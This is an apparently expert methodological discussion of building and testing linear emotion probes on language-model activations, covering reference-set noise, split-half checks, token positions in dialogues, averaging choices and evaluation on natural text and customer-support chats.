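Suppose the scatter spreads evenly over 250 dimensions, so that each has a variance of $0.1D^2$. Suppose also that the emotions' positions on the valence axis have a variance of $0.3D^2$, since Hollowell found that the main axis carried 27 to 32% of the variance among emotion vectors in Gemma 2. Averaging nine stories leaves a noise variance of $0.1D^2/9 \approx 0.011D^2$ along that axis, which reduces the correlation with human ratings by a factor of

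$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.011/0.3}} \approx 0.98.$$

The correlation hardly changes because the noise along this one axis is small compared with the differences between emotions. But a fear direction includes noise from all 250 dimensions. Nine stories could therefore be plenty to separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones but far too few to tell fear from anxiety.

The results of van der Ben and colleagues show a possible sign of such instability. They computed a valence direction at every layer of Apertus-8B, using stories that Apertus had written. The absolute cosine similarity between directions from different layers never exceeded 0.49, although the pattern of similarities among emotions was almost constant over long stretches of layers. They suggest that these directions may be noise, but the experiment can't rule out that the layers really encode valence along different directions.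 The reported correlations are also somewhat inflated because they are the best over all the layers tested.

Hollowell measured the noise in a set of 1,200 stories per emotion with a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the old. In each of six Gemma 2 models, he drew 1,200 stories per emotion with replacement from the existing 1,200, recomputed the vectors, and repeated this 1,000 times. The standard deviation was about 0.003 for the correlation with valence and 0.009 to 0.023 for the correlation with arousal. Having human ratings for only 45 of the emotions limited the precision of these comparisons far more than the noise from the stories did.

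If the noise grows as the square root of the reduction in stories, going from 1,200 to nine would multiply these standard deviations by about 11.5, to roughly 0.03 for valence and 0.10 to 0.27 for arousal. This rough estimate is relevant to another result from van der Ben and colleagues. The peak correlation with arousal was 0.41 and 0.45 in their two models with stories by Gemma, and at most 0.21 with stories by Apertus. They attribute the gap to the content of the stories because it appeared in both models. But both models received the same nine stories per emotion, so a chance feature of those stories would also have affected both. A second batch of stories from both Gemma and Apertus would help separate these explanations.

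Good classification doesn't require an accurate direction either. In the illustration with 250 dimensions, a probe built from ten stories scores new fear stories about $0.53D$ above the rest on average, with a standard deviation of about $0.32D$ in each group. If the scores are normally distributed and the other emotions don't differ much from one another, the AUROC is 0.88. With 1,200 stories it would be 0.99. A builder who looked only at the AUROC might settle for ten stories, even though the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.53 with the true one.

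Real measurements show the same gap. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) built sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on the same topic. They repeatedly divided 15 topics (60 pairs) into two groups, built a direction from each group and took the cosine between the two directions. Across four models, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the model with the lowest average cosine in Yoruba, a classifier at the same layer still predicted sentiment with 62.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Directions built from averages were more consistent than those built with logistic regression in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and method of reading the activations.

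An inaccurate direction does more damage when the probe is used on a different kind of text. On new stories, the error $e$ mostly adds scatter to the scores. Dialogues differ from stories by a constant offset, and any part of that offset that lies along $e$ raises or lowers every turn's score by the same amount. Two fear probes built from different batches of stories could then rank the turns of a chat similarly but give different estimates of how frightened the customer is overall.

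### What more of the same text cannot fix

Suppose that each kind of text, such as short stories or support chats, gives its own fear direction. It consists of a part $v$ that all kinds share and a part of length $B$ that belongs to that kind alone. If these separate parts are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another, and the reference set has equal numbers from $K$ kinds, the expected cosine with the shared direction is

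$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{V}{nD^2} + \dfrac{B^2}{KD^2}}}.$$

Only the first of the two fractions shrinks as $n$ grows. The table again uses $V = 25D^2$ and sets $B = D$, so each kind's own part is as large as the shared part.

| Total examples | One kind | Four kinds | Ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1,200 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

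With these numbers, 100 examples of four kinds work better than 1,200 of one kind. With only ten examples, variety makes little difference because most of the error comes from noise. The original emotion stories cover 100 topics, but they are all short fiction written by one model. Bootstrapping the stories can't reveal the resulting bias, because every resample has the same genre and writer.

For real concepts, $B$ probably varies a great deal. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that vectors for the same concept could have a low cosine similarity when they were built from different collections of images. Said and colleagues compared directions from messages by native speakers of Hausa and Yoruba with directions from human translations of English messages. The median cosine similarity was 0.34, although some of the difference was due to sampling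 noise. Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Getting different directions from two kinds of text is therefore a reason to test the probe on both, but it doesn't prove that the probe will fail on one of them.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether the number or the variety of examples matters more. Checkervarty trained linear probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. He trained each probe on 10 to 590 of them and, for most training-set sizes, drew eight random samples. He tested the probes on 14 sets with 6,462 conversations in all. The main results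 are for Gemma-3-27B-IT, with repeats on three smaller models.

To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}.$$

Here $A(n)$ is the AUROC after training on $n$ conversations, $L$ is the floor, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, $m$, is the number of conversations at which the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median half-gain size was 22 conversations for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

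One possible explanation is that instruction following is harder to learn. Another is that its test sets are more varied, with six kinds of conversation compared with four for each of the other concepts. These include needless refusals, answers that contradict a supplied document, and answers that repeat an earlier turn. Checkervarty separated the two explanations by training on one kind at a time. For the synthetic part of this test, he used only conversations whose writers had a description of each kind, so the half-gain sizes below are not directly comparable with the overall medians.

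| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median half-gain size, training on all kinds, synthetic | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Same, training on all kinds, real | 16 | 20 | 75 |
| Same, only the target's own kind, synthetic | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Same, only the target's own kind, real | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| Share of the gain left without the target's own kind, synthetic | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC from one kind to the others, synthetic | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
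| AUROC from one kind to the others, real | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

When the examples and the test were of the same kind, all three concepts needed similar numbers of examples, but they differed in how much examples of one kind helped on another. For high-stakes situations, a medical transcript was nearly as useful as a chatbot conversation, even when the probe was tested on chatbot conversations. For instruction following, examples of refusals did little to help the probe detect contradicted documents. Checkervarty attributes 79% (synthetic data) and 66% (real data) of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other concepts to this lack of transfer.

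The number of kinds alone doesn't explain the gap. High-stakes situations and harmful replies each had four quite different kinds, yet examples of one kind still substituted fairly well for examples of another. The choice of concept and test set accounted for 42 to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. Who wrote the conversations, which model was studied and how detailed the writing instructions were together accounted for less than 10%.

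Adding conversations to a narrow training set could even make the probe worse. One writer knew only the definition of instruction following and one pair of examples. A probe trained on 80 of that writer's conversations reached an AUROC of 0.78, but with 590 it reached only 0.71, perhaps because the extra conversations reinforced a pattern that the test sets didn't share. Synthetic examples of the right kind also levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, while real ones reached at least 0.99 on every test set. More synthetic examples from the same writers would not have closed that gap, because the writers had missed something about the real conversations.

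The exact counts are less certain than the pattern. There were only three concepts, and for about a third of the curves, the uncertainty in the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. Checkervarty also decided when to stop training using at least a few hundred real labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets, so a probe built without real data might do worse.

These are trained probes, and no published study seems to report similar curves for emotion probes built from averages. The closest comparison, from Checkervarty, used the difference between class means as the probe. When built on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested on another, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 for high-stakes situations, 0.85 for harmful replies and 0.82 for instruction following. On real conversations, the scores fell to 0.62, 0.63 and 0.60. An averaged probe may therefore need examples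 from every kind of conversation, even for a concept where a trained probe does not. Emotion probes could behave differently, but a builder has little reason to assume they will.

### Checking a reference set

A split-half test estimates the noise without any new data. The builder divides the examples into two halves, computes a direction from each and takes the cosine $r$, then averages it over many random divisions. Each half has $n/2$ examples and its own independent noise, so the derivation above gives

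$$r \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2V/(nD^2)}.$$

Solving for the noise gives an expected cosine of $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ between the full-set direction and the true direction, where $r$ is the split-half cosine. A split-half cosine of 0.8 corresponds to 0.94, and one of 0.3 corresponds to 0.68. The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown correction from psychological testing. Said and colleagues also use it, but warn that its assumptions may not hold for activations.

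The two halves should not share topics or writers, because shared quirks raise the agreement between them. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows this in a speech model, using emotion directions from recordings of ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from the speakers' voices. With different speakers in each half, the "angry" directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, which hardly distinguishes anger from surprise, because the cosine between "angry" and "surprise" was 0.60. For "sad", the agreement between halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with any other emotion. It is therefore useful to compare split-half agreement with the cosine to the nearest other emotion.

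High agreement can also come from something other than the concept. In one model, Said and colleagues found a layer where the Yoruba sentiment directions agreed at 0.94, but the sentiment direction at that layer was almost identical to one that separated long messages from short ones (absolute cosine 0.997).

A learning curve on natural text shows whether more examples would help. For a fear probe, the builder could draw 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 stories per emotion, several times at each size, and score the same labelled support chats with every probe. If the AUROC is still rising at 1,000, the set is too small. If it levels off at 0.7, more stories from the same source are unlikely to help, and the builder should try other kinds of text or question whether an averaged direction suits the concept. The builder should also plot the average score, because the AUROC doesn't change when all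 the scores shift together.

The number of labelled chats limits how precisely the curve can be measured. With 50 frightened turns and 50 others, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing the probes on the same turns reduces the error in their difference, but a gain of 0.01 would still be hard to detect.

Some of the natural text can go into the reference set, as long as the builder keeps it separate from the test cases. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting improved probes trained on synthetic data. Keeping the synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples. For emotions, labelled text already exists in some settings. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses 7,417 natural texts, each labelled with a single emotion, to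 build directions for eight emotions, and tests them on held-out texts from the same collection and on a separate collection of dialogues.

A leave-one-kind-out test checks for gaps in coverage. A bank might list fraud reports, missed mortgage payments, cards declined abroad and messages that quote a scam email. For each kind, the builder computes the fear direction without it and scores the conversations of that kind. The builder then compares those scores with the scores from a second direction, which includes that kind but uses the same total number of examples, so that a drop can't come from having fewer examples. If leaving out fraud reports barely changes their scores, the other kinds cover them. If the AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.65, the set needs its own examples of fraud reports, and probably of any other kind of conversation the bank left off its list.

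Checkervarty offers a rough way to turn such tests into a budget. With $K$ kinds, and an average AUROC of $T$ when a probe trained on one kind scores the others, a mixed set needs about

$$1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind to reach half of its gain. For five kinds and $T = 0.8$, the multiplier is 2.6. With 7 to 17 examples per kind, that comes to between 18 and 44 examples for half the gain, and several times more to get close to the plateau. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured multiplier on 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations, and on 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. For an averaged emotion probe, whose noise can shrink at a different rate, the bank would have to measure the number of examples per kind itself.

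## Choosing where in a dialogue to read the score

A reference story has one main character and one label, so it is clear whose emotion its average activation should reflect. In a dialogue, the two speakers may feel different emotions, and either may talk about other people. A probe gives a score at every token. Some scores mostly reflect what the customer has just said, and others reflect the tone of the reply the model is about to write, so the analyst has to choose tokens that fit the question.

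### The end of the message and the start of the reply

In the chat format that Sofroniew and colleagues used, the word "Assistant" and a colon come before each reply. The colon is the last token the model processes before it starts writing, and its activations there determine the first word of the reply. The researchers compared the scores at the colon with those at the full stop near the end of the user's message.

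The researchers wrote eight messages for which a suitable reply would differ in emotion from the message itself. In one, the user's boss has just fired them after fifteen years, without warning. In another, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The correlation between the scores at the full stop and at the colon was only 0.11. It is probably higher in ordinary chats, where an assistant often shares a user's excitement, because the researchers chose these messages to make the two speakers' emotions differ. But the result shows that a reading at one position can't replace a reading at the other.

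The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the scores over those tokens. The scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the reply's scores, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the full stop. The colon is therefore the better place to read the score when predicting a reply's tone before the model writes it. However, the experiment covers only the openings of replies. In its reply to the dismissed user, the model calls the situation rough and gets as far as "A few thoughts:", so the test excluded the practical advice that presumably followed.

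The three correlations are hard to reconcile. If they all described the same set of scores, the correlation between the full stop and the reply could be at most

$$0.11 \times 0.87 + \sqrt{(1 - 0.11^2)(1 - 0.87^2)} \approx 0.586,$$

which is just under the reported 0.59. Rounding could explain the excess, but then the full stop and the colon together would have to predict the reply's scores almost perfectly. More likely, the 0.11 comes from a different selection of scores, and it is safer to treat it as a separate result.

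Hollowell tried to detect the emotion in twelve short messages, such as one from a user whose dog had died, by applying emotion probes to the last token of each message in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The intended emotion never had the highest raw score. The probes had very different average scores at this position, so some of them probably scored high whatever the message said. After he subtracted each probe's mean over the twelve messages, the intended emotion was among the fifteen highest for every message. Hollowell introduced this correction only after the planned analysis had failed, and he regards the result as only suggestive.

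The large offsets are a reason to use a separate baseline for each position. Averaging over a whole story mixes nouns, verbs and commas, but a score read at the colon always comes from the same token in the same place, so anything those colons have in common will shift every score. The bank should compare the score at the colon before a reply with scores at the same colon in its ordinary chats, and the score at the end of a customer's message with scores at the ends of other messages.

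In 77% of the examples that Bollepally and colleagues tested, the score for the user's emotion was lower in the model's reply than in the user's message. This drop doesn't show that the model lost track of the emotion, because a good reply to a furious user rarely expresses fury itself.

### Context and other people within a turn

An analyst can also read the score at tokens in the middle of a turn. Late layers carry earlier context into neutral words, as in the messages about the anniversary party, but the signal there can be faint. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the difference in the happiness score peaked at "throwing", near the start of the shared description, stayed small through the rest of it, and was large again at the colon.

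The score at a word can also depend on which person the word refers to. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a statement that mentions both people again. Where a word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, the score for calm was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. If a customer says in turn two that her sister is terrified and mentions the sister again in turn nine, the fear score at "sister" could rise even though the customer is calm. The texts were short and named the emotions outright, so they don't show how well this works across a long chat.

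Pasted text causes a similar problem. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' test scenarios, an assistant reads company emails and discovers that an executive is having an affair. The score for "desperate" rose sharply on an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair secret. That email was part of the user's turn, but the desperation was the executive's, so an average over the turn would not measure the user's emotion. For the same reason, the bank would need to score a pasted scam email separately from the customer's own words.

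The score can also rise later than the event that explains it. When a user asked for help with a contract but forgot to attach it, the score for "surprised" was minimal on the request but spiked in the model's written reasoning, at the words stating that there was no file. An analyst would have missed the spike by checking only the user's turns, and might have missed it by checking only the final reply. When a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, the score should be read separately on that text.

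### Separate directions for the two speakers

So far, the choice has been which tokens to read with a probe built from stories. But a model could also represent a customer's fear differently depending on who is speaking. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues randomly assigned an emotion to each speaker in dialogues of six to ten exchanges. They grouped the activations by whose emotion they were looking for and whose turn the tokens came from, which gave four directions for each emotion.

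| | Read on the user's turns | Read on the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For example, the top right cell for "afraid" comes from the assistant's turns in dialogues with a frightened user. If the model that writes the dialogues follows its instructions, the assistant's own emotions vary at random across them and mostly average out.

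The two present-speaker directions were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker directions. But the present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, so a change along one barely changes the score along the other. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic character names gave almost the same directions. The model therefore seems to distinguish whoever is speaking from the person they are speaking to, rather than the user from the assistant.

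The story-based directions were closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker ones. A story-based fear probe should therefore respond to the customer's fear on the customer's turns, but on the assistant's turns it mostly measures fear in the assistant's own words. Even when the score on an assistant turn is low, the activations may still contain plenty of information about the customer's fear, and detecting it requires the other-speaker direction.

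An other-speaker score can be ambiguous because the direction seems to include the present speaker's reaction. The present-speaker directions most similar to the one for an angry other speaker are those for "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). The researchers also steered the model with other-speaker directions as it answered a plain greeting. It apologized for the inconvenience when steered with the direction for an angry user, and offered reassurance when steered with the one for a frightened user. Other results were harder to interpret. The direction for a surprised user made the model write a welcome to a luxury car dealership, and the closest matches to a happy user included "disgusted" and "horrified". A high other-speaker score for anger could therefore mean that the customer is angry, that the assistant is apologetic, or both.

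Probes built from dialogues and probes built from stories don't always agree, even on the present speaker's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues compared them on short messages with implicit emotion and found a mean r-squared of 0.66, so one probe's scores explained about two thirds of the variance in the other's. Agreement was much lower for "calm" and "loving". On 6,300 conversations with replies written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, they found a mean correlation of 0.65, which gives about 0.42 when squared. Agreement therefore appears to be looser in longer and more realistic conversations, though the comparison is rough because the average of the squares need not equal the square of the average. A bank that wants to know whether its assistant sounds calm should still probably score some chats with both kinds of probe.

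### The search for a lasting emotional state

The story-based scores mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, unlike the sadness of a person who gets terrible news, which usually lasts even while they read a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues call the representations behind these scores local. They also looked for a lasting one, a direction that would show a character's emotion at every token, even when the character was talking about something else.

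This was the purpose of the fifteen-emotion classifier that did poorly on natural documents. Its training data consisted of five kinds of text, each with a preamble describing how a character feels. The researchers used activations from the character's own turns and kept 10% of the data for testing.

| What the character does after the preamble | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Talks in a way that fits the emotion | 0.71 |
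| Hides it behind a different emotion | 0.76 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story about characters with a different emotion | 0.76 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.83 |

Guessing would give 0.07, so the classifier appeared to track emotions that the character never expressed. But it failed on natural documents, where its scores were also very low. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that it may have overfitted to peculiarities of the training texts.

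Their prompts suggest what those peculiarities could be. The instructions generally require the preamble to state the character's emotion explicitly, whereas ordinary documents rarely begin with a note on how the speaker feels. Later tokens can attend to that statement, so the classifier may have learned to recognize traces of it. For four of the five kinds, the writing model also generated the preamble and the text after it from a single prompt, so the emotion could have influenced its word choice.

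The neutral-topic dialogues help to separate these explanations. The researchers took existing dialogues and added only a preamble leading into each one, so the wording of the dialogue couldn't reveal the emotion. Accuracy fell to 0.39, which is still far above guessing, so some information from the preamble must have reached the later turns. Wording could partly explain the higher accuracy on the other kinds of dialogue. Oddly, the classifier also did slightly better on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones. A classifier that measured emotion directly should do at least as well on the open ones, but one that had learned how the writer constructs scenes with hidden feelings might not.

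Testing on a held-out 10% of the data couldn't have exposed these problems, because the held-out texts came from the same prompts as the training texts and had the same kinds of preamble. Training on four kinds of text and testing on the fifth would be a stricter check, but all five would still share the preambles. The natural documents gave such a different result because they had no preambles.

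Sofroniew and colleagues also made directions by averaging dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another. They used 100 dialogues for each of 210 pairs of emotions. The direction for hidden anger scored highest on passages where people denied being angry or said everything was fine. It responded when users insulted the assistant and received calm replies, but not when they described injustices and the replies were openly negative. If it represented an inner state, it should have responded to open anger too. Steering with these directions typically made characters deny their feelings.

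The researchers use "deflection" for cases where the situation suggests an emotion that the speaker doesn't show. The deflection directions had very low cosine similarity with the story-based ones, so a story-based anger probe could easily miss a customer who is politely hiding their anger. An anger deflection probe might catch it, but that probe also responded to some strongly positive messages, and the researchers could not explain why.

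### Remembering or looking back

Models can still use information about earlier emotions, even though no lasting state was found. A transformer keeps information about every earlier token in the conversation, and its attention mechanism can retrieve that information when it becomes relevant. In turn nine, a model could therefore respond to distress that a customer expressed in turn two, even if the distress score was near zero in every turn between.

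Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for retrieval in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, using pairs of prompts such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same prompt with "rotten". While the model processed one version, they replaced a single head's output at the final token with that head's output from the other version. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference toward the other version's emotion word. Their final set contained four to twenty heads, out of hundreds in each model.

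Tang and colleagues then made these heads attend more strongly to the words they already attended to most, and tested the models on longer dialogues with emotional cues in earlier turns. Macro-F1, an average over emotions that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 52.3 to 59.9 in Gemma3-4B, from 55.3 to 58.0 in Qwen3-4B and from 60.3 to 63.2 in LLaMA3-8B. Changing random heads from the same layers gave no such gains. This suggests that the models do use earlier emotional words when they have to name an emotion. But the researchers found the heads with prompts that ask for an emotion word, so the experiment doesn't rule out that something persists when a conversation is about something else.

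As the small Llama model that Bollepally and colleagues studied wrote its reply, it gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as other words. This also fits with retrieval, although attention alone doesn't show what information the model took from those words.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that emotion remains detectable in activations after hundreds of tokens. This could mean either that the model holds a lasting state or that it keeps retrieving the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a lasting state exists in a form their probes can't detect, such as one that doesn't correspond to a single direction. One test would be to prevent later tokens from attending to the emotional passage. If the score persisted, the tokens in between must have carried the information forward.

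If the fear score in a chat rises in turn two, falls to the baseline in turn three and rises again in turn nine, that does not necessarily mean the customer calmed down in between. The score may have fallen only because the customer was giving their account number.

### Averaging without losing the conversation

Scores on single tokens are noisy, so most analysts average over a stretch of text. The choice of stretch affects how much the average hides. Suppose the dismissed user reports the dismissal, and the assistant calmly suggests some practical steps. The user then writes that they can't pay next month's mortgage, and the assistant, still calm, gives more advice. The scores below are invented, and zero is the level in ordinary chats.

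| Part of the chat | Tokens | Desperate | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports the dismissal | 20 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Assistant replies | 180 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| User can't pay the mortgage | 20 | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| Assistant replies | 180 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Average over all tokens** | **400** | **0.05** | **0.94** |
| **Average over the user's tokens** | **40** | **2.25** | **−1.40** |

The average over all tokens describes a calm chat with an ordinary level of desperation. Turn by turn, the scores show a user in distress whose desperation doubles after the first reply. The average hides this because it weights each turn by its length. If turn $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and a mean score of $m_k$, the average over the chat is

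$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k n_k m_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

The user wrote 40 of the 400 tokens, so the user's words carry a tenth of the weight in the average. If the assistant had written 380 tokens in each reply instead of 180, the average for "desperate" would have fallen to −0.08, even though neither speaker sounded any different. A bank that compared averages across chats could therefore conclude that its customers were happier when the assistant's replies were just longer.

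Giving every turn equal weight removes the effect of turn length but still mixes the two speakers. Averaging over only the user's turns avoids this and gives 2.25 in the example, but it hides the rise from 1.5 to 3.0. Averaging over only the assistant's turns suits questions about the assistant, and Sofroniew and colleagues ranked over 6,000 transcripts this way. For a support chat, it is usually worth keeping a separate mean for each turn and plotting the speakers as separate lines.

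Taking the highest token score in the chat avoids dilution, but it tends to give longer chats higher scores. If token scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 200 would average about 2.7, and the highest of 3,000 about 3.5. In a real chat, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the exact values would differ, but the highest score would still tend to increase with length.

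The highest-scoring token is also often uninformative on its own. When Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the single highest-scoring token for each emotion, 52.6% of these tokens were numerals, punctuation, whitespace or function words such as "the". For random directions, the figure was 66.0%. Many of the numerals came from placeholders for people's names. But the passages around the peaks mostly fitted the emotion. A mean over a short window, perhaps 20 tokens, is therefore a better way to find a brief outburst than a single peak, as long as the window doesn't run from one speaker's turn into the next.

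Sofroniew and colleagues coloured each token in a transcript by its score relative to the 99th percentile of score magnitudes in that transcript. This makes changes within a chat easy to see, but a mild chat can look as vivid as a desperate one, so comparing chats requires scores on a common scale.

Three positions, two kinds of probe, three layers and three ways to average give 54 different readings of the same chats. If none of them were related to customer complaints, and each had a 5% chance of appearing to be, we would still expect two or three to appear related. The analyst should therefore choose the reading before looking at the results, or choose it on one set of chats and test it on another.

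## Testing the probe on natural text and conversations

Once the bank has decided where in a chat to read its fear score, it can compare the scores with people's judgments of real text. Going straight from reference stories to live support chats would change the genre, writers, length and number of speakers at once. If the probe then did poorly, the bank couldn't tell which change was responsible, so it learns more by changing a few things at a time.

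### Five tests, from stories to live chats

| Test | What is new | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out stories | Only the individual stories | The direction isn't specific to the stories that went into it |
| Another genre, such as letters written to order | Genre and format | The score doesn't depend on the habits of short fiction |
| Single messages by people | The writers, and how openly they show emotion | The probe works on text that nobody wrote for a probe |
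| Replayed conversations | Length, several speakers, changes of subject | The score picks out the right turns in a long exchange |
| On-policy conversations | The probed model wrote the assistant's turns | The probe works where the bank will use it |

A drop in AUROC from one test to the next helps narrow down the cause. Suppose the AUROC is 0.97 on held-out stories, 0.95 on letters, 0.90 on customers' single messages and 0.70 on replayed chats. The probe evidently works on customers' writing, so the drop on chats probably comes from their length or the mix of speakers. The bank could rescore the same turns with the rest of the chat removed. If the AUROC returns to 0.90, the earlier turns were interfering with the score. If it stays at 0.70, the turns themselves are harder than the single messages, perhaps because customers say less about their feelings mid-chat.

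Testing a probe on held-out stories gives the weakest evidence that it works on realistic conversations, as the fifteen-emotion classifier showed. Holding out whole topics makes this test a little stricter.

The same chat can be on-policy for one model and replayed for another. If the bank's assistant runs on the probed model, its stored chats are on-policy. When the bank moves to a newer model and builds a new probe, those chats become replays, because the new model might have answered differently. Even if the new probe does well on them, the bank still needs to test it on chats with the new model.

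Text written as a chat message can also be clear-cut. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve short messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, the user has an eviction notice and no savings. In another, someone is breaking into the user's apartment. At the colon before the reply, the scores were highest mainly where the probe matched the message. This shows that the probes work without the emotion word or the story format. But every message evokes a single strong emotion in two or three sentences, so the result belongs with the second test, not the third.

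### When averages agree but single texts are misread

Reichman and colleagues ran the broadest test on human-written text, using the neutral sentences rewritten in several emotions as their reference set. They tested five models on eight collections, which cover English and five other languages and include Reddit comments, tweets, news headlines, German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian comments on YouTube and Facebook, and French texts for children. The collections also differ in style from the reference set, whose sentences average about 26 words, compared with 9 in the Reddit comments and 6 in the headlines.

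For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations on the rewritten sentences and on the human-written texts, and took the cosine between the two averages. The mean cosine was between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model and whether the texts were in English. However, linear classifiers identified the emotion of single texts with an average accuracy of only 0.39 to 0.47.

The two results are compatible because averaging removes most of the differences between individual texts. Suppose there are nine emotions, and a text's score for its own emotion is on average 1.25 standard deviations higher than its score for any other. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the right emotion comes first is

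$$P = \int \varphi(x - 1.25)\, \Phi(x)^8 \, dx \approx 0.44,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one of the eight wrong emotions scores below $x$. Guessing would give 0.11. If we average 400 texts with the same emotion, the noise shrinks to a twentieth, and the gap grows from 1.25 to 25 standard deviations. The averages are then almost certain to point to the right emotion, although more than half of the single texts do not.

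Such a probe may still be good. In the same example, a text's score for its own emotion has a 0.81 probability of being higher than its score for any given other emotion. The same scores can therefore give an accuracy of 0.44 among nine emotions and an AUROC of 0.81 for one emotion against another. The bank only wants to separate frightened turns from the rest, so an AUROC for fear would be more useful to it than accuracy across all emotions.

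Reichman and colleagues don't give the number of texts per emotion in each collection, so it is hard to tell how far the reported accuracies exceed guessing. Their steering experiments use nine emotion labels, which suggests an accuracy of 0.11 for random guesses. But if 40% of the comments in a collection are neutral, a classifier can reach 0.40 by always answering "neutral", without using the text at all. Anyone who reports accuracy should also report the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

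One collection, of tweets about news events, probably makes the averages misleadingly low. Four of the five models had an accuracy of exactly 0.11 on it in both English and Spanish, while the base version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.55 in English and 0.50 in Spanish. Since four models had the same chance-level accuracy in both languages, a fault in the labels or the classifiers seems more likely than a property of the tweets. Without this collection, the average accuracy of those four models rises to between 0.51 and 0.56.

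The tweets also show that agreement between averages or distances reveals little about single texts. Reichman and colleagues measured how much the distances between texts with the same emotion changed from the rewritten sentences to each collection. A ratio of 1, the ideal, means that the distances neither stretched nor shrank. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the ratio was nearly perfect for both the English tweets (1.04) and the French texts (1.02), but the accuracy was 0.11 on the tweets and 0.60 on the French texts.

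As a control, the researchers applied the same measures to maths word problems. The stretch ratio averaged 29, which clearly separated the maths problems from the tweets. Another measure, which adds up squared differences between distances, did not separate emotional from unemotional text, because it was worse for the emotional headlines (0.36) than for the maths problems (0.28). Cosines between averages need a similar control. If anger in the rewritten sentences had a cosine of 0.9 with both anger and joy in the tweets, the high value would come from whatever all the texts share.

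### Conversations that the probed model did not write

Published tests on whole conversations mostly concern other concepts. McKenzie and colleagues used texts generated by GPT-4o to train probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They removed examples that a simple word-count classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". They tested the probes, which read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, on six collections, one of them synthetic. The collections included medical dialogues, posts about mental health, and prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The average AUROC was above 0.91, which is encouraging because the test texts differ greatly from the training texts.

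However, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the low-stakes cases, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model that read the text directly caught 55%. A high AUROC often comes with a modest detection rate at a strict threshold. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.91 would put the group means 1.9 standard deviations apart. A threshold that 1% of the low-stakes cases exceed would be 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so only about a third of the high-stakes cases would exceed it.

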